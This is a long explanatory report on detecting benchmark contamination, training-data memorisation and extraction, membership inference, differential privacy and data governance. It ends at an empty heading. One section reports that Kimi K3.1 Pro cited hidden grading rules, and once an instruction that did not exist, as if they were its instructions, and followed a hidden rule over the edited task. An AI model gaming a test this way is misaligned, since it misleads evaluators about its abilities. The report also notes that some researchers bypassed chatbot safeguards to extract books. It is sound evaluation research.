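If a model assigns a higher probability to the published order of the test questions than to any of 99 random shuffles, the p-value is 0.01. For an uncontaminated model, each of the 100 orders is equally likely to rank first, so the chance of this result is at most 1%. This limit holds however easy the questions are, because every order contains the same questions.

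The test depends on the published order of the questions being arbitrary. If they are sorted by topic or difficulty, even a clean model may assign a higher probability to that order, and the test will give a false positive. It can also miss contamination if developers shuffled the examples before training, or if the training data contains only scattered questions or paraphrases. A high p-value therefore does not prove that a model is clean. Even when the p-value is low, the test cannot identify which questions leaked or measure how much they raised the score.

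### Completing old questions and writing new ones

Completion probes need only the model's text output. The auditor supplies the first half of a test question and checks whether the model produces the second half word for word. A match is easy to understand, but Qin and colleagues point out that it can have other causes, because the first half of a question makes much of the rest predictable. The probe also misses many texts that the model saw in training. Lau and colleagues gave models 50 tokens of a text and compared the next 50 with the original. This method reached an AUROC of 0.732. They attribute the misses to the fact that models can rarely recite prose that appeared only about once in their training data.

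To make a fresh replica of a test, an auditor writes new questions in the style and at the difficulty of the old ones. The auditor then compares the model's accuracy on the two sets, without having to determine whether the old questions were in the training data. This works on any model that will answer questions, and it reveals a drop in accuracy even if the training data contains paraphrases of the old questions rather than exact copies.

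This method depends on the new questions being as hard as the old ones. If a model gets 90% on the old questions and 82% on the new ones, the new ones may be harder, or the developers may have tuned the model to the old format without using the test questions. With 200 new questions, the 95% margin of error around 82% is about five percentage points either way, so a replica of that size could not reliably detect a score inflated by three points. MaxxBench extends the idea to coding by changing the requirements of familiar tasks.

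### Audits of closed models

Lau and colleagues also developed a method for models whose training data and probabilities are unavailable. The auditor has the model predict the next token of a document and checks the prediction, then repeats the test with extracts from three similar documents placed in front. The extracts tend to correct wrong predictions if the document is new to the model, but to make right predictions wrong if the model has memorised it.

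The contamination score is the share of changed predictions that got worse. In a patent from one model's training data, the extracts corrected 2 predictions and spoiled 11, for a score of 85%. In a patent from 2025, which the model could not have trained on, they corrected 10 and spoiled 1, for a score of 9%. Only about one prediction in ten changes, so checking every token would waste most of the queries. Lau and colleagues check 16 tokens per document, chosen from sequences that the document shares with the extracts. An audit of 100 documents takes at most 3,200 queries.

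Without using any probabilities, this method reached an AUROC of 0.952 for whole datasets on the 11 base models, close to CoDeC's result. For single documents the AUROC was about 0.74, so the method is much better at judging a benchmark than one question. The result may also be somewhat inflated, because the datasets from outside the training data were all more recent, and a model may react to newer language as well as to unfamiliar text.

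The audit failed on five commercial models, so its results are not evidence for or against test questions in their training data. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly replied as assistants instead of continuing the text, and produced the expected token at only about 1% of positions. For Kimi K2.6 and two DeepSeek models, datasets that were very likely in the training data scored little higher than datasets from 2026. Strong models already predict most ordinary text correctly, so the extracts can change few of their predictions. The method also requires the auditor to write the start of the model's reply, which some providers no longer allow.

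Post-training may make detection harder still. In the models that Lau and colleagues tested, supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, mostly left the signal intact. The AUROC fell for only one model, from 0.910 to 0.859. They did not test reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that the model wrote itself, so a model can learn to pass a particular test without the benchmark's text becoming any more probable. Singh cites 2025 research in which post-training obscured the signs of exposure, and another team's detector built specifically for contamination during reinforcement learning. It is still unclear how well an auditor can detect such contamination in a closed model.

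### How much exposure raises a score

Finding a test question in the training data does not show that exposure changed the result, because the model might have solved the question anyway or retained nothing from it. To measure the effect, a researcher has to compare the same model on the same questions with and without exposure. Singh's *LeakScale*, from September 2026, does this with 2,048 newly written "families" of programming and database tasks.

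Every task leaves out one value, which the model has to choose from four options. For example, a task might ask for all orders above the threshold registered under a certain code and offer 100, 250, 400 and 900. Nothing in the task reveals which threshold belongs to the code, so a model without inside information can only guess and will be right 25% of the time. Singh ran all four versions of each task beforehand to confirm that exactly one passed every hidden check.

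Singh then trained two adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters, for each model and type of task. Singh trained one on the correct values for half the families and the other on the correct values for the remaining half. Every family therefore has one adapter that was trained on its answer and one that was not, and both received the same amount of training. This cancels out the differences in difficulty between leaked and clean questions that distort most comparisons.

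| Model and task | Not exposed | Exposed | Gain (points) | Gain after rewording | Gain after changing names and structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, database | 24.83% | 28.05% | 3.22 | 3.21 | 3.28 |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 24.65% | 31.85% | 7.20 | 7.50 | 2.80 |
| Gemma 4 31B, database | 25.01% | 35.67% | 10.66 | 10.31 | 5.60 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 24.98% | 29.24% | 4.26 | 4.09 | 4.51 |

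The 95% interval for every gain excludes zero. Rewording the tasks made almost no difference, while changing the names and structure of the data or program reduced two of the four gains by about half or more. Removing exact copies from the training data would therefore not be enough to protect a test of this kind.

The gains are real but far smaller than complete recall would produce. Gemma's gain on the database tasks is about what a model would achieve by recalling 14% of the answers and guessing the rest. The equivalent figure for Mistral is 4%. These gains are modest given that training repeated each informative record 32 times.

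Subtracting these figures from another model's score would be unreliable. The larger model gained more on database tasks and the smaller one gained more on Python, so model size alone does not predict the effect. Singh also set the strength of the adapters and the randomness of the answers separately for each combination, which could explain some of the variation. Each adapter comes from a single training run, so the intervals don't cover differences between runs.

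### Copies, model size, temperature and length

Exposure in *LeakScale* came after pre-training and concerned single facts. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) added test questions to the pre-training data and asked models for full written solutions. They trained dozens of models from scratch, with 34 million to 344 million parameters, on web text with 0 to 3,162 added copies of the MATH test set. This test set has 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions.

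With up to about ten copies of the test set in the training data, scores stayed near those of uncontaminated models. At around 100 copies they jumped to nearly the maximum, and larger models benefited more from the same number of copies. The test set is about 1.4 million tokens long, so 100 copies are a large share of the training data, roughly 2% of the 6.9 billion tokens used to train the largest model.

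It took far fewer copies of the test to lower a model's loss on the reference solutions than to raise its score. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted a curve to the losses of the clean models and extended it to unlimited computing power, where it levelled off at 3.594. Almost all the contaminated models had a lower loss than that, including those trained with a single copy. If the curve holds that far, no amount of training without the test could lower the loss as much as including one copy. A low loss is therefore evidence that a model has seen the test, but a poor guide to how much its benchmark score is inflated.

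Further training can weaken the effect of leaked test questions. Continued training on fresh text reduced the leaked solutions' share of the training data and raised the contaminated models' loss on them. Fine-tuning on MATH's separate training problems lowered the test loss of models that had seen fewer than ten copies of the leaked solutions but raised it for those that had seen more. The heavily contaminated models were learning to solve new problems while forgetting the solutions they had memorised, and the forgetting raised their loss more than the learning lowered it.

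Scores also depend heavily on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks tokens. At zero, the model always picks the most likely token, and higher values make unlikely tokens more common. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of models with ten copies or fewer. With 1,000 copies, the same change cut the score by a factor of 40, to the level of a clean model.

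Long memorised solutions are harder to reproduce than short ones because the model has to get every token right. If a model has a 99% chance of picking the right token each time, it will reproduce 100 tokens without error 37% of the time, but 400 tokens only 2% of the time. In the largest model trained on 316 copies of the test, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 lowered accuracy by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by almost 100% on solutions of 400 tokens. At temperature zero, length had almost no effect on the most contaminated models. Multiple-choice tests lack this protection against memorisation because the answer may be a single letter.

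Rewording had different effects in the two studies. When Schaeffer and colleagues rephrased the problems or changed the numbers, their models' scores fell to practically zero, even after training on hundreds of copies of the originals. The gains in *LeakScale* persisted. The most likely reason is the kind of information that leaked. A rephrased LeakScale task still contains the same code and needs the same value, so a stored fact remains useful. A rephrased MATH problem no longer triggers the memorised solution, and models this small could not work out the answer without it. The models in *LeakScale* are also 20 to 900 times larger. A drop after rewording is thus good evidence of memorisation, but a stable score does not rule out contamination.

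### Base models that write out the test

In November 2026, Qin and colleagues used a continuation probe to show how contaminated some released models are. Evaluators usually give a base model a few solved examples followed by a test question and stop it once it has answered, but Qin and colleagues let it continue. A base model normally invents more questions in the same style. Some of these models instead wrote out other questions from the same test set, in order and with the correct answers.

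After solving problem 66 of HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base continued with problems 67 to 70 and their reference solutions. It also reproduced the original misspelling "examble". This is much stronger evidence than an ordinary completion probe provides, because the prompt contained no part of those problems.

The study covered four public base models and 20 benchmarks. An item counted as leaked only if the model's output contained the complete question, any options or accompanying passage, and the reference answer. Differences in capitals and spacing did not matter, but a paraphrase or an equivalent program was not a match. The table gives the share of items reproduced on four of the benchmarks, then the average scores over all 20:

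| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview (Tencent) | MiMo-V2.5 (Xiaomi) | ERNIE-5.5-Flash (Baidu) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (code) | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
| Average score as reported | 77.95 | 79.86 | 80.01 | 85.17 |
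| Average with leaked items counted as wrong | 76.48 | 78.55 | 75.03 | 68.55 |

All four models reproduced 13% to 14% of WinoGrande, but Qin and colleagues do not treat these matches as evidence of leakage. WinoGrande's sentences come in pairs that differ by one word, so a model can produce the second from the first. A model cannot produce entire HumanEval solutions this way. The results show that the test items were in ERNIE's training data, but not how they got there or whether anyone at Baidu included them on purpose.

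Test questions that leak into a base model's training data also affect later research, because many teams build on public base models. A team that fine-tunes such a model and sees its GSM8K score rise may have taught it to reason better, or may only have made the memorized answers easier to retrieve.

### What the adjusted score gets wrong

Qin and colleagues call the average in the last row of the table the "Anti-Hack score". ERNIE drops from first place to last on this score. The score is useful for showing how much of a result depends on leaked items, but it can be far too low as an estimate of ability because it treats every leaked item as one the model would have failed, when the model might have solved many of them without help.

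The alternative is to remove leaked items from both the numerator and the denominator, as in the earlier example of the 1,000 programming tasks. The study's percentages are detailed enough to calculate this for three of ERNIE's benchmarks:

| Benchmark | As reported | Leaked items counted as wrong | Leaked items removed | Share of items left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 100% | 3.7% | 100% | 3.7% |
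| OpenBookQA | 98.6% | 14.2% | 97% | 14.6% |
| GSM8K | 91.2% | 17.2% | 86% | 19.9% |

ERNIE did almost as well on the items it did not reproduce as on those it did. This could mean that the model is good at these benchmarks and the leak added only a few points, or that the remaining items leaked too and the probe missed them. The percentages fit both explanations, and the six remaining HumanEval problems are too few to judge by. Testing the model on new questions of the same difficulty would help to show which is right.

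The probe misses some leaks. HumanEval+ uses the same programming problems as HumanEval, with stricter tests and different reference solutions. ERNIE reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval but only 6.1% of HumanEval+, because the solutions it had memorised did not match those in HumanEval+. The adjusted score therefore removes almost none of its credit for HumanEval+, although the leaked solutions would help there too. The probe also misses reworded questions for the same reason, and any that the model has memorised but does not write out. A result of 0% means only that the probe found no complete match.

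### Hidden test rules in Kimi K3.1 Pro

Contamination can also involve the grading rules. Many agent benchmarks give the model a task description and run hidden tests on the result, and some of these tests check for details the description doesn't mention. In November 2026, R40 Research reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, stated Terminal-Bench grading rules that were missing from the task description as if they were part of its instructions. According to Qin and colleagues, R40 Research found this in 23.3% of K3.1 Pro's attempts and in none by its predecessor, Kimi K3.

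Qin and colleagues repeated the tests on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and found the same pattern. They let each model attempt 63 tasks, and an automatic judge looked for hidden rules that had not appeared in the instructions or any tool output. It found possible examples in 9 tasks (14.3%) for K3.1 Pro and 1 (1.6%) for K3. When the team started the model's reasoning with a request to list its instructions, the figures rose to 34 of 66 tasks (51.5%) for K3.1 Pro and 6 of 66 (9.1%) for K3.

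One task is to harmonise a melody in the style of a Bach chorale. The description gives no vocal ranges, but K3.1 Pro listed all four ranges that the hidden test checks. In another task, the model considered an additional correction to a measurement. Despite noting a physical reason for doubt, it rejected the correction, citing an instruction that did not exist. Its answer fell within the range that the hidden test accepts.

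The comparison with K3 points to post-training as the source. K3.1 Pro is a post-trained version of K3 (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*), so the two models share their pre-training. According to Moonshot's announcement, as summarised in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the new model received substantially more reinforcement learning, across hundreds of kinds of task. If these included Terminal-Bench tasks or close copies, the model could have learned the hidden rules from the reward alone, without seeing the text of the tests. It could also have learned them from written examples used for fine-tuning, and the published results are not enough to tell which.

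An individual match may not be the result of a leak. Choirs have conventional vocal ranges, so a model that knows music theory could produce plausible limits without one, and asking a model to list instructions may encourage it to invent some. The judge was also a language model, and Qin and colleagues describe its findings as candidates. However, guessing does not easily explain another of R40's results. When the researchers edited a task file to contradict a hidden rule, K3.1 Pro still followed the hidden rule, although a model that had only guessed a convention should have followed the new instruction.

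## Training data that can be recovered from a model

Outsiders can exploit a model's memorisation in two ways. Extraction gets the model to reproduce stored text, while membership inference only tries to find out whether a particular text was in the training data.

### Why models memorise

For most text, a model can lower its loss by learning general patterns. A rare string such as an account number follows no pattern, so the model can predict it only by storing it. One appearance may change the parameters too little to store the string, but each further copy pushes them in the same direction.

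Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, found that models reproduce more training text when the model is larger, when the training data contains more copies of a passage and when the prompt is longer. All three relationships are log-linear, so going from 10 copies to 100 adds about as much memorisation as going from 1 to 10. A longer prompt brings out more of what the model has already stored.

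Language models memorise their training data very unevenly, and nobody can yet fully explain why they store one passage and not another. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) reports that some earlier estimates put the share of training sequences memorised between 0.1% and 10%.

### When reproduced text counts as memorised

Researchers usually test for extraction by taking 100 tokens of known training text, prompting the model with the first 50 and checking whether it continues with exactly the other 50. They generally consider a match of that length, about 37 words, too long to be a coincidence.

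Shorter matches are much weaker evidence. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, tested OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data. They compared 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data with 5,000 passages from entries dated after its training cutoff, which it could not have memorised:

| Length of continuation | Exact matches, training text | False-positive rate, from later text |
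|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

At 10 tokens, the false-positive rate is about a quarter of the apparent extraction rate. The 50-token rate comes from a single match, to text that the model had in fact seen. The later passages may be slightly harder to predict because they cover newer events, which would make the true false-positive rate at 10 tokens a little higher.

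Comparisons of this kind also allow a precise definition. Under the one that Cooper and colleagues propose, a text is extractably memorised if it meets two conditions:

- The model gives it a higher probability than comparable text from outside the training data would get.
- A fixed procedure will produce it within a realistic number of attempts, n, with a probability of at least, say, 95%.

If a model produces a given text with probability p on each attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.1%, a 95% chance requires about 3,000 attempts. For p = 10⁻²¹, it requires about 3 × 10²¹ attempts, which would take almost seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts a second.

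Probabilities that low can still be evidence of memorisation. Cooper and colleagues compared *The Da Vinci Code*, which was in the training data of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, with a later book by the same author. By their test the model had memorised 68.5% of the novel, which is the relevant figure for whether the model contains the book. Whether users will see the text depends more on how easily it can be extracted, and only 12.3% would come out word for word within 100,000 attempts per passage.

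### From fragments to whole books

Researchers first extracted training data from a large language model, OpenAI's GPT-2, in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020). According to the survey *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023), the attackers had the model generate many texts, removed the duplicates and ranked the rest by signs of memorisation, such as being much more probable under the large model than under a smaller one. They then checked the top candidates against the training data.

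In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues recovered gigabytes of training data from open models. They also caused ChatGPT to depart from its conversational style and emit training data at 150 times its normal rate.

These studies measured averages over many documents, which can hide a few works that a model has stored almost completely. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, therefore measured individual books. They ran more than 3,000 experiments on 14 models and 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000. They chose half of the 200 at random and the other half to include popular books, obscure ones and works by authors who were suing Meta.

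Their program moved through each book ten characters at a time and calculated the probability that the model would continue each 50-token prompt with the exact next 50 tokens. The table gives the share of a book covered by passages above a given probability, for three models trained on Books3:

| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
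| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |

Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 0.6% of random Books3 sequences, but nearly all of one *Harry Potter* book and of George Orwell's *1984*. Given the first few words of the *Harry Potter* book, it generated a near-perfect copy of the whole text. For most of the 200 books tested, less than 2% of the text was extractable even from this model.

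The control experiments make these results convincing. In a novel published after Llama's training, only the copyright notice and popular quotations passed the 0.1% threshold. Longer prompts of up to 800 tokens did not change this, although they recovered more of the books that the model had trained on.

### Extraction from commercial models

Commercial chatbots have safeguards that open base models lack, including training to refuse such requests and filters on the output. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four of them in August and September 2025. They supplied the opening words of a book, asked for the continuation and kept asking for more. To be cautious, they counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words. These are the best single runs for the same *Harry Potter* book:

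| Model | Share of the book recovered | Did the researchers have to bypass safeguards? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

The table does not rank the models by risk, because the researchers used different settings for each. They mostly chose books that Llama 3.1 was known to have memorised, yet most runs recovered 10% or less. The figures show that such safeguards can fail, but they don't measure how well current ones work, because all four models are now old.

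A later study, *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, fine-tuned commercial models and reported recovering up to 85–90% of a book. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, disputes this figure, mainly because it counts matches of only five words, pooled from about 100 times as much generated text as the book contains. The prompts were also detailed summaries that could give away the wording, and the study had no control test on unseen books. Cooper, a co-author of several studies that use the 50-token standard, accepts that the longest matches, of hundreds of words, are genuine. The OLMo results support the objection to short matches, since even 10-token matches produced many false positives.

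### Membership inference

Membership inference can reveal a secret even if the model reproduces none of its training text. If a hospital trained a model only on the records of patients with a certain disease, anyone who learns that a person's record was included also learns that person's diagnosis.

The simplest attack treats a low loss as a sign of membership, as in the tests for leaked benchmark questions, and easy text misleads it in the same way. The likelihood-ratio attack, from *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021), instead asks what loss to expect on this particular example. The attacker trains many reference models similar to the target, some with the example x and some without it, and records each model's loss on x. The attacker then fits a bell curve to each group and calculates:

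Λ = p(target's loss on x | trained with x) / p(target's loss on x | trained without x)

Suppose the losses average 2.0 in the models trained with x and 2.6 in the others, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in both groups. If the target model's loss is 2.1, Λ is about 20, so this loss is about 20 times as likely if the model was trained on x as if it was not. The attacker declares x a member if Λ exceeds a threshold, and the choice of threshold determines the false-positive rate.

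That rate has to be very low because non-members usually far outnumber members. Suppose an attacker tests 10,000 people, of whom 100 were in the training data:

| Threshold | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 50% | 5% | 50 | 495 | 9% |
| Strict | 10% | 0.1% | 10 | about 10 | about 50% |

A strict threshold finds fewer members of the training set, but the attacker can be much more confident in each one. Researchers therefore report the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate. The AUROC averages over all thresholds, so it can be low even when an attack identifies a few people in the training data with near certainty.

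The attack takes a lot of compute because every reference model has to be trained. For *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained more than 4,000 reference models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters each, on web text. With 128 reference models per attack and a single pass through the training data, the attack's AUROC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699 and did not rise or fall steadily with model size.

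Repeating the training data made the attack stronger. When the researchers trained a model with 44 million parameters twice on half the data instead of once on all of it, the attack's AUROC rose from 0.620 to 0.744. They found no correlation between how exposed an example was to membership inference and how easy it was to extract, so a model that passes one test may still fail the other.

### The dispute over membership benchmarks

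Outsiders cannot train reference models for a commercial system, and many providers return only text. *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild* (Yi and Li, 2026) describes an attack for this situation. It repeatedly prompts the model for the next word of a document and scores how often the answer is right. A second version also gives credit for words with similar meanings. Both versions compare this score with the model's score when unrelated, unseen text is placed before the document.

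| Model | AUROC, exact words | True positives at 5% false positives | AUROC, similar words | True positives at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.902 | 71.7% | 0.757 | 21.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.808 | 37.2% | 0.867 | 51.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.774 | 32.7% | 0.754 | 29.2% |

These figures seem much better than those of Hayes and colleagues, but the members were Wikipedia events added in 2015 and 2016, and the non-members were events from March to September 2025. The later events may be harder for a model to predict because they are new, whether or not it memorised the earlier articles. The true-positive rates are also imprecise because, with 110 non-members left for testing, a 5% false-positive rate means about five texts.

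Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) reviewed eight earlier benchmarks in *OLMo-Detect*, and four had the same flaw of separating members from non-members by date. Their own benchmark draws both groups from the same sources and matches them on word frequencies and, where possible, on date and quality. It also excludes non-members that share much text with the training data. As a check, they trained a classifier to separate the groups by their words alone, without access to the language model, and it did no better than guessing.

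On these matched texts, the best of 18 attacks reached an average AUROC of only 0.68. When the researchers deliberately mismatched the groups, AUROCs moved by up to 0.42, enough to make a useless attack look excellent. *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) reports a similar bias in simulations. Yi and Li's results therefore show that their method can separate old articles from new ones, but not that a particular document was in a commercial model's training data. For auditors who cannot obtain properly matched non-members, *Shift-aware score transport for privacy auditing without retraining* (2026) proposes estimating the scores those non-members would have received.

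### Removing duplicates

Models memorise text more when it is repeated, so developers can reduce memorisation by deleting duplicates before training. This takes few resources and need not harm the model. However, a model can still memorise a text that appears only once, and a search for exact copies misses edited ones. Famous passages also occur inside thousands of otherwise different documents. Microsoft did not train Phi 4 on whole copyrighted books, but in the 2025 book study the model reproduced passages from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama that one of those books quotes.

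Developers also repeat good sources on purpose. The training mixture for Google's Gemma 2 27B, which had been filtered for personal information, could include the same document up to seven times.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one example can affect the finished model. Let M be the training procedure, and let D and D′ be datasets that differ in one example. Training is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible models:

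P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A smaller ε gives stronger protection, and δ is a small allowance for cases where the ε bound does not hold. To meet this condition, developers cap how much each example can influence each parameter update, then add random noise.

*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a model with 1 billion parameters that Google trained with differential privacy from the start. The privacy guarantee for each sequence of 1,024 tokens has an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Since e² is about 7.4, an attack that wrongly flags 0.1% of sequences outside the training data can correctly flag at most about 0.74% of those in it. An attacker who starts out 50% sure that a sequence was in the training data can become at most 88% sure, and one who starts at 1% can reach at most about 7%.

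The guarantee applies to each sequence separately, so it is weaker for a person whose data fills many sequences, or for a sequence that is repeated. For a sequence that appears seven times, the factor of e² becomes e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million, which is practically no guarantee. The model did better than this worst case when Google tested it on about a million training samples. Google detected no memorisation, exact or approximate, whereas every ordinary Gemma model in the comparison had some.

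The cost is a less capable model:

| Benchmark | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (easy science questions) | 51.78 | 71.34 | 51.10 |
| HellaSwag (choosing the next sentence) | 39.09 | 61.04 | 47.91 |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 11.24 | 39.75 | 6.00 |

Google says VaultGemma performs roughly as well as ordinary models from five years earlier. Some of the gap between it and Gemma 3 may come from other differences in training. But the large loss on TriviaQA makes sense, because a method that suppresses the influence of single examples will also suppress facts that appear in only a few examples.

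*Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (November 2026) still used VaultGemma as the privately pre-trained model in its tests. Google has used private fine-tuning on larger models, with several billion parameters, according to *JAX-Privacy* (2026). Private fine-tuning protects only the fine-tuning data and does not remove anything the model memorised in pre-training.

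### Output filters and unlearning

An output filter compares a model's answer with protected text and blocks matches. Developers can add one to a finished system without retraining, but it does not protect a model whose parameters are public, since users can run the model without the filter. A filter that looks for exact copies also misses slightly altered ones. In the *Da Vinci Code* experiment, the share recoverable within 100,000 attempts rose from 12.3% to 18.7% when Cooper and colleagues allowed up to five token edits per passage.

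Unlearning tries to remove the text from the model. The reliable way is to retrain without the data, which is very expensive for a large model and still fails if other copies remain in the training data. Cheaper methods adjust the existing parameters until the model stops producing the text, but the model may still contain it. Cooper's note describes earlier experiments in which fine-tuning ChatGPT brought back news articles that the normal version would not reproduce. A failed extraction attempt therefore cannot prove that unlearning worked, because another prompt or a little more training may recover the text.

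### GEMA v OpenAI

In a case about the lyrics of nine German songs, the Munich Regional Court considered whether memorised text inside a model is legally a copy. The claimant, the music rights society GEMA, argued that ChatGPT reproduced large parts of the lyrics in response to simple questions. Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) reports that on 11 November 2025 the court largely upheld GEMA's claims for an injunction, information and damages. The court dismissed a separate claim about altered lyrics attributed to the wrong people.

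The court held that storing the lyrics in the model's parameters and reproducing them in its output both infringed copyright, according to CMS's *GEMA vs. OpenAI*. On this reasoning, an output filter could stop the infringement by reproduction but not the infringement by storage. According to Conventus Law, the court acknowledged that developers cannot easily remove training data from a model but still made them responsible for preventing further infringements.

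Ahmed and colleagues discuss two US judgments in which the courts found that training on copyrighted books can be fair use, with limitations. The plaintiffs had not shown that the models could reproduce substantial parts of their books.

The Munich judgment is not final. The case tracker *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists it as pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich. In *OpenAI appeal of German copyright ruling looks to focus on 'memorization' question*, MLex expects the appeal to focus on whether memorisation counts as reproduction. The EU's Court of Justice may also clarify the law in C-250/25, a Hungarian case that the Munich court referred to.

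## Data governance as a safeguard against leakage

Data governance is the set of rules and records an organisation uses to control its data, from collection to deletion. Tests on a finished model find only some leaks, and outsiders can rarely run the better tests on a commercial system. Good records let a developer check directly whether a test item, or a closely related item, is in the training data, often before training starts.

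### What to record when data arrive

Take a hospital group that collects chest X-rays to train a pneumonia detector. Some facts are easy to write down when a scan arrives and hard to reconstruct later:

| Record | Example | Leak it helps to block |
|---|---|---|
| Source and date | Scanner 2, north hospital, 14 March 2025 | Training on scans from after the test period |
| Person or group | Patient 4071 | The same patient in training and test data |
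| Time each value became available | Diagnosis code added on 19 March | Features that nobody has at the time of prediction |
| Parent item | Cropped from scan 88213 | Edited copies of one scan on both sides |
| Fingerprint | A code calculated from the file | Exact duplicates |

A fingerprint, or hash, is a short string that a program calculates from a file's contents. Identical files always have the same hash, but changing one pixel in an image produces a completely different one. Comparing hashes therefore finds exact copies with little computation but misses a scan that someone has resized.

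Data cleaning must preserve the record of where each item came from. A program that crops, relabels, translates or merges items must copy the identifiers of the original items into the record of the result. If staff cut scan 88213 from patient 4071 into four images, each image keeps the patient's number, so a split by patient will put all four in the same set. For text written by a language model, the record should include the model's name and any examples in the prompt, since those examples may contain test questions.

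An auditor can check the records by picking items at random and tracing each one back to its source. If 60 traces all succeed, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of the records are broken. However, a trace will not expose a false entry that fits the rest of the record, and LeakBench's provenance check failed for the same reason. A web page's address also does not show that its author copied a test question from somewhere else.

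The same records help with privacy. If a patient withdraws consent, staff can find and delete everything derived from that patient's scans before the next training run. Deduplication and differential privacy limit what a model memorises from the remaining data.

### Datasheets

A datasheet is a document that accompanies a dataset and answers a standard list of questions about how and why its creators made it. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the idea in 2018, borrowing it from the sheets that come with electronic components. Several of the questions are relevant to leakage, such as whether the dataset contains redundant items, whether items are related to one another and how its creators recommend splitting it. Answering the questions can uncover problems. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) mentions earlier work in which researchers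 working with datasheets found duplication in BookCorpus, a collection of books used to train language models.

Adoption was slow. *Reusable Templates and Guides For Documenting Datasets and Models* (2021) reported that even the most popular datasets mostly lacked such documentation. In July 2022, only 1,925 (28%) of the 6,758 datasets on the platform Hugging Face had a non-empty dataset card, the platform's version of a datasheet. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (2024), a later analysis of 7,433 cards, found that 86.0% of the 100 most downloaded datasets had cards with text in every suggested section, compared with 7.9% of datasets that nobody had downloaded.

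A dataset card can have text in every section and still omit what a reader needs to find a leak. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) checked the documentation of 100 popular datasets from four repositories for specific facts. Instructions for using the data were the most common entry, while information on maintenance and on how the data were produced was very poor. A researcher needs that information to notice that several rows describe one patient, or that a new version has moved old test items into the training set. The audits measured how complete the documentation was, and none compared leakage in datasets with and without documentation, so the evidence that datasheets prevent leaks is still indirect.

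### Freezing the split

A split registry is a list that assigns every item to the training, validation or test set and records the item's hash. The team completes the registry before fitting the first model and stores it where model developers cannot change it. Without a registry, someone who reruns the splitting code with a different random seed can unknowingly move old test items into the training set.

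New data complicate this, because patient 4071 may return next year and a fresh random split could put the new scan on the other side. One solution is to calculate the assignment from the patient's number:

test set if hash(patient number) mod 10 < 2, otherwise training set

Here the hash is read as a whole number, and "mod 10" means the remainder after dividing by ten, so about 20% of patients go into the test set. The same patient number always gives the same hash, so all of a patient's scans stay in the same set. Before each training run, a program can recalculate the file hashes and stop if any file has changed or any patient appears in both sets. The method fails if one person has two patient numbers, for instance after a hospital merger, or if a developer still has an old copy of the test scans.

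### Keeping test items out of training text

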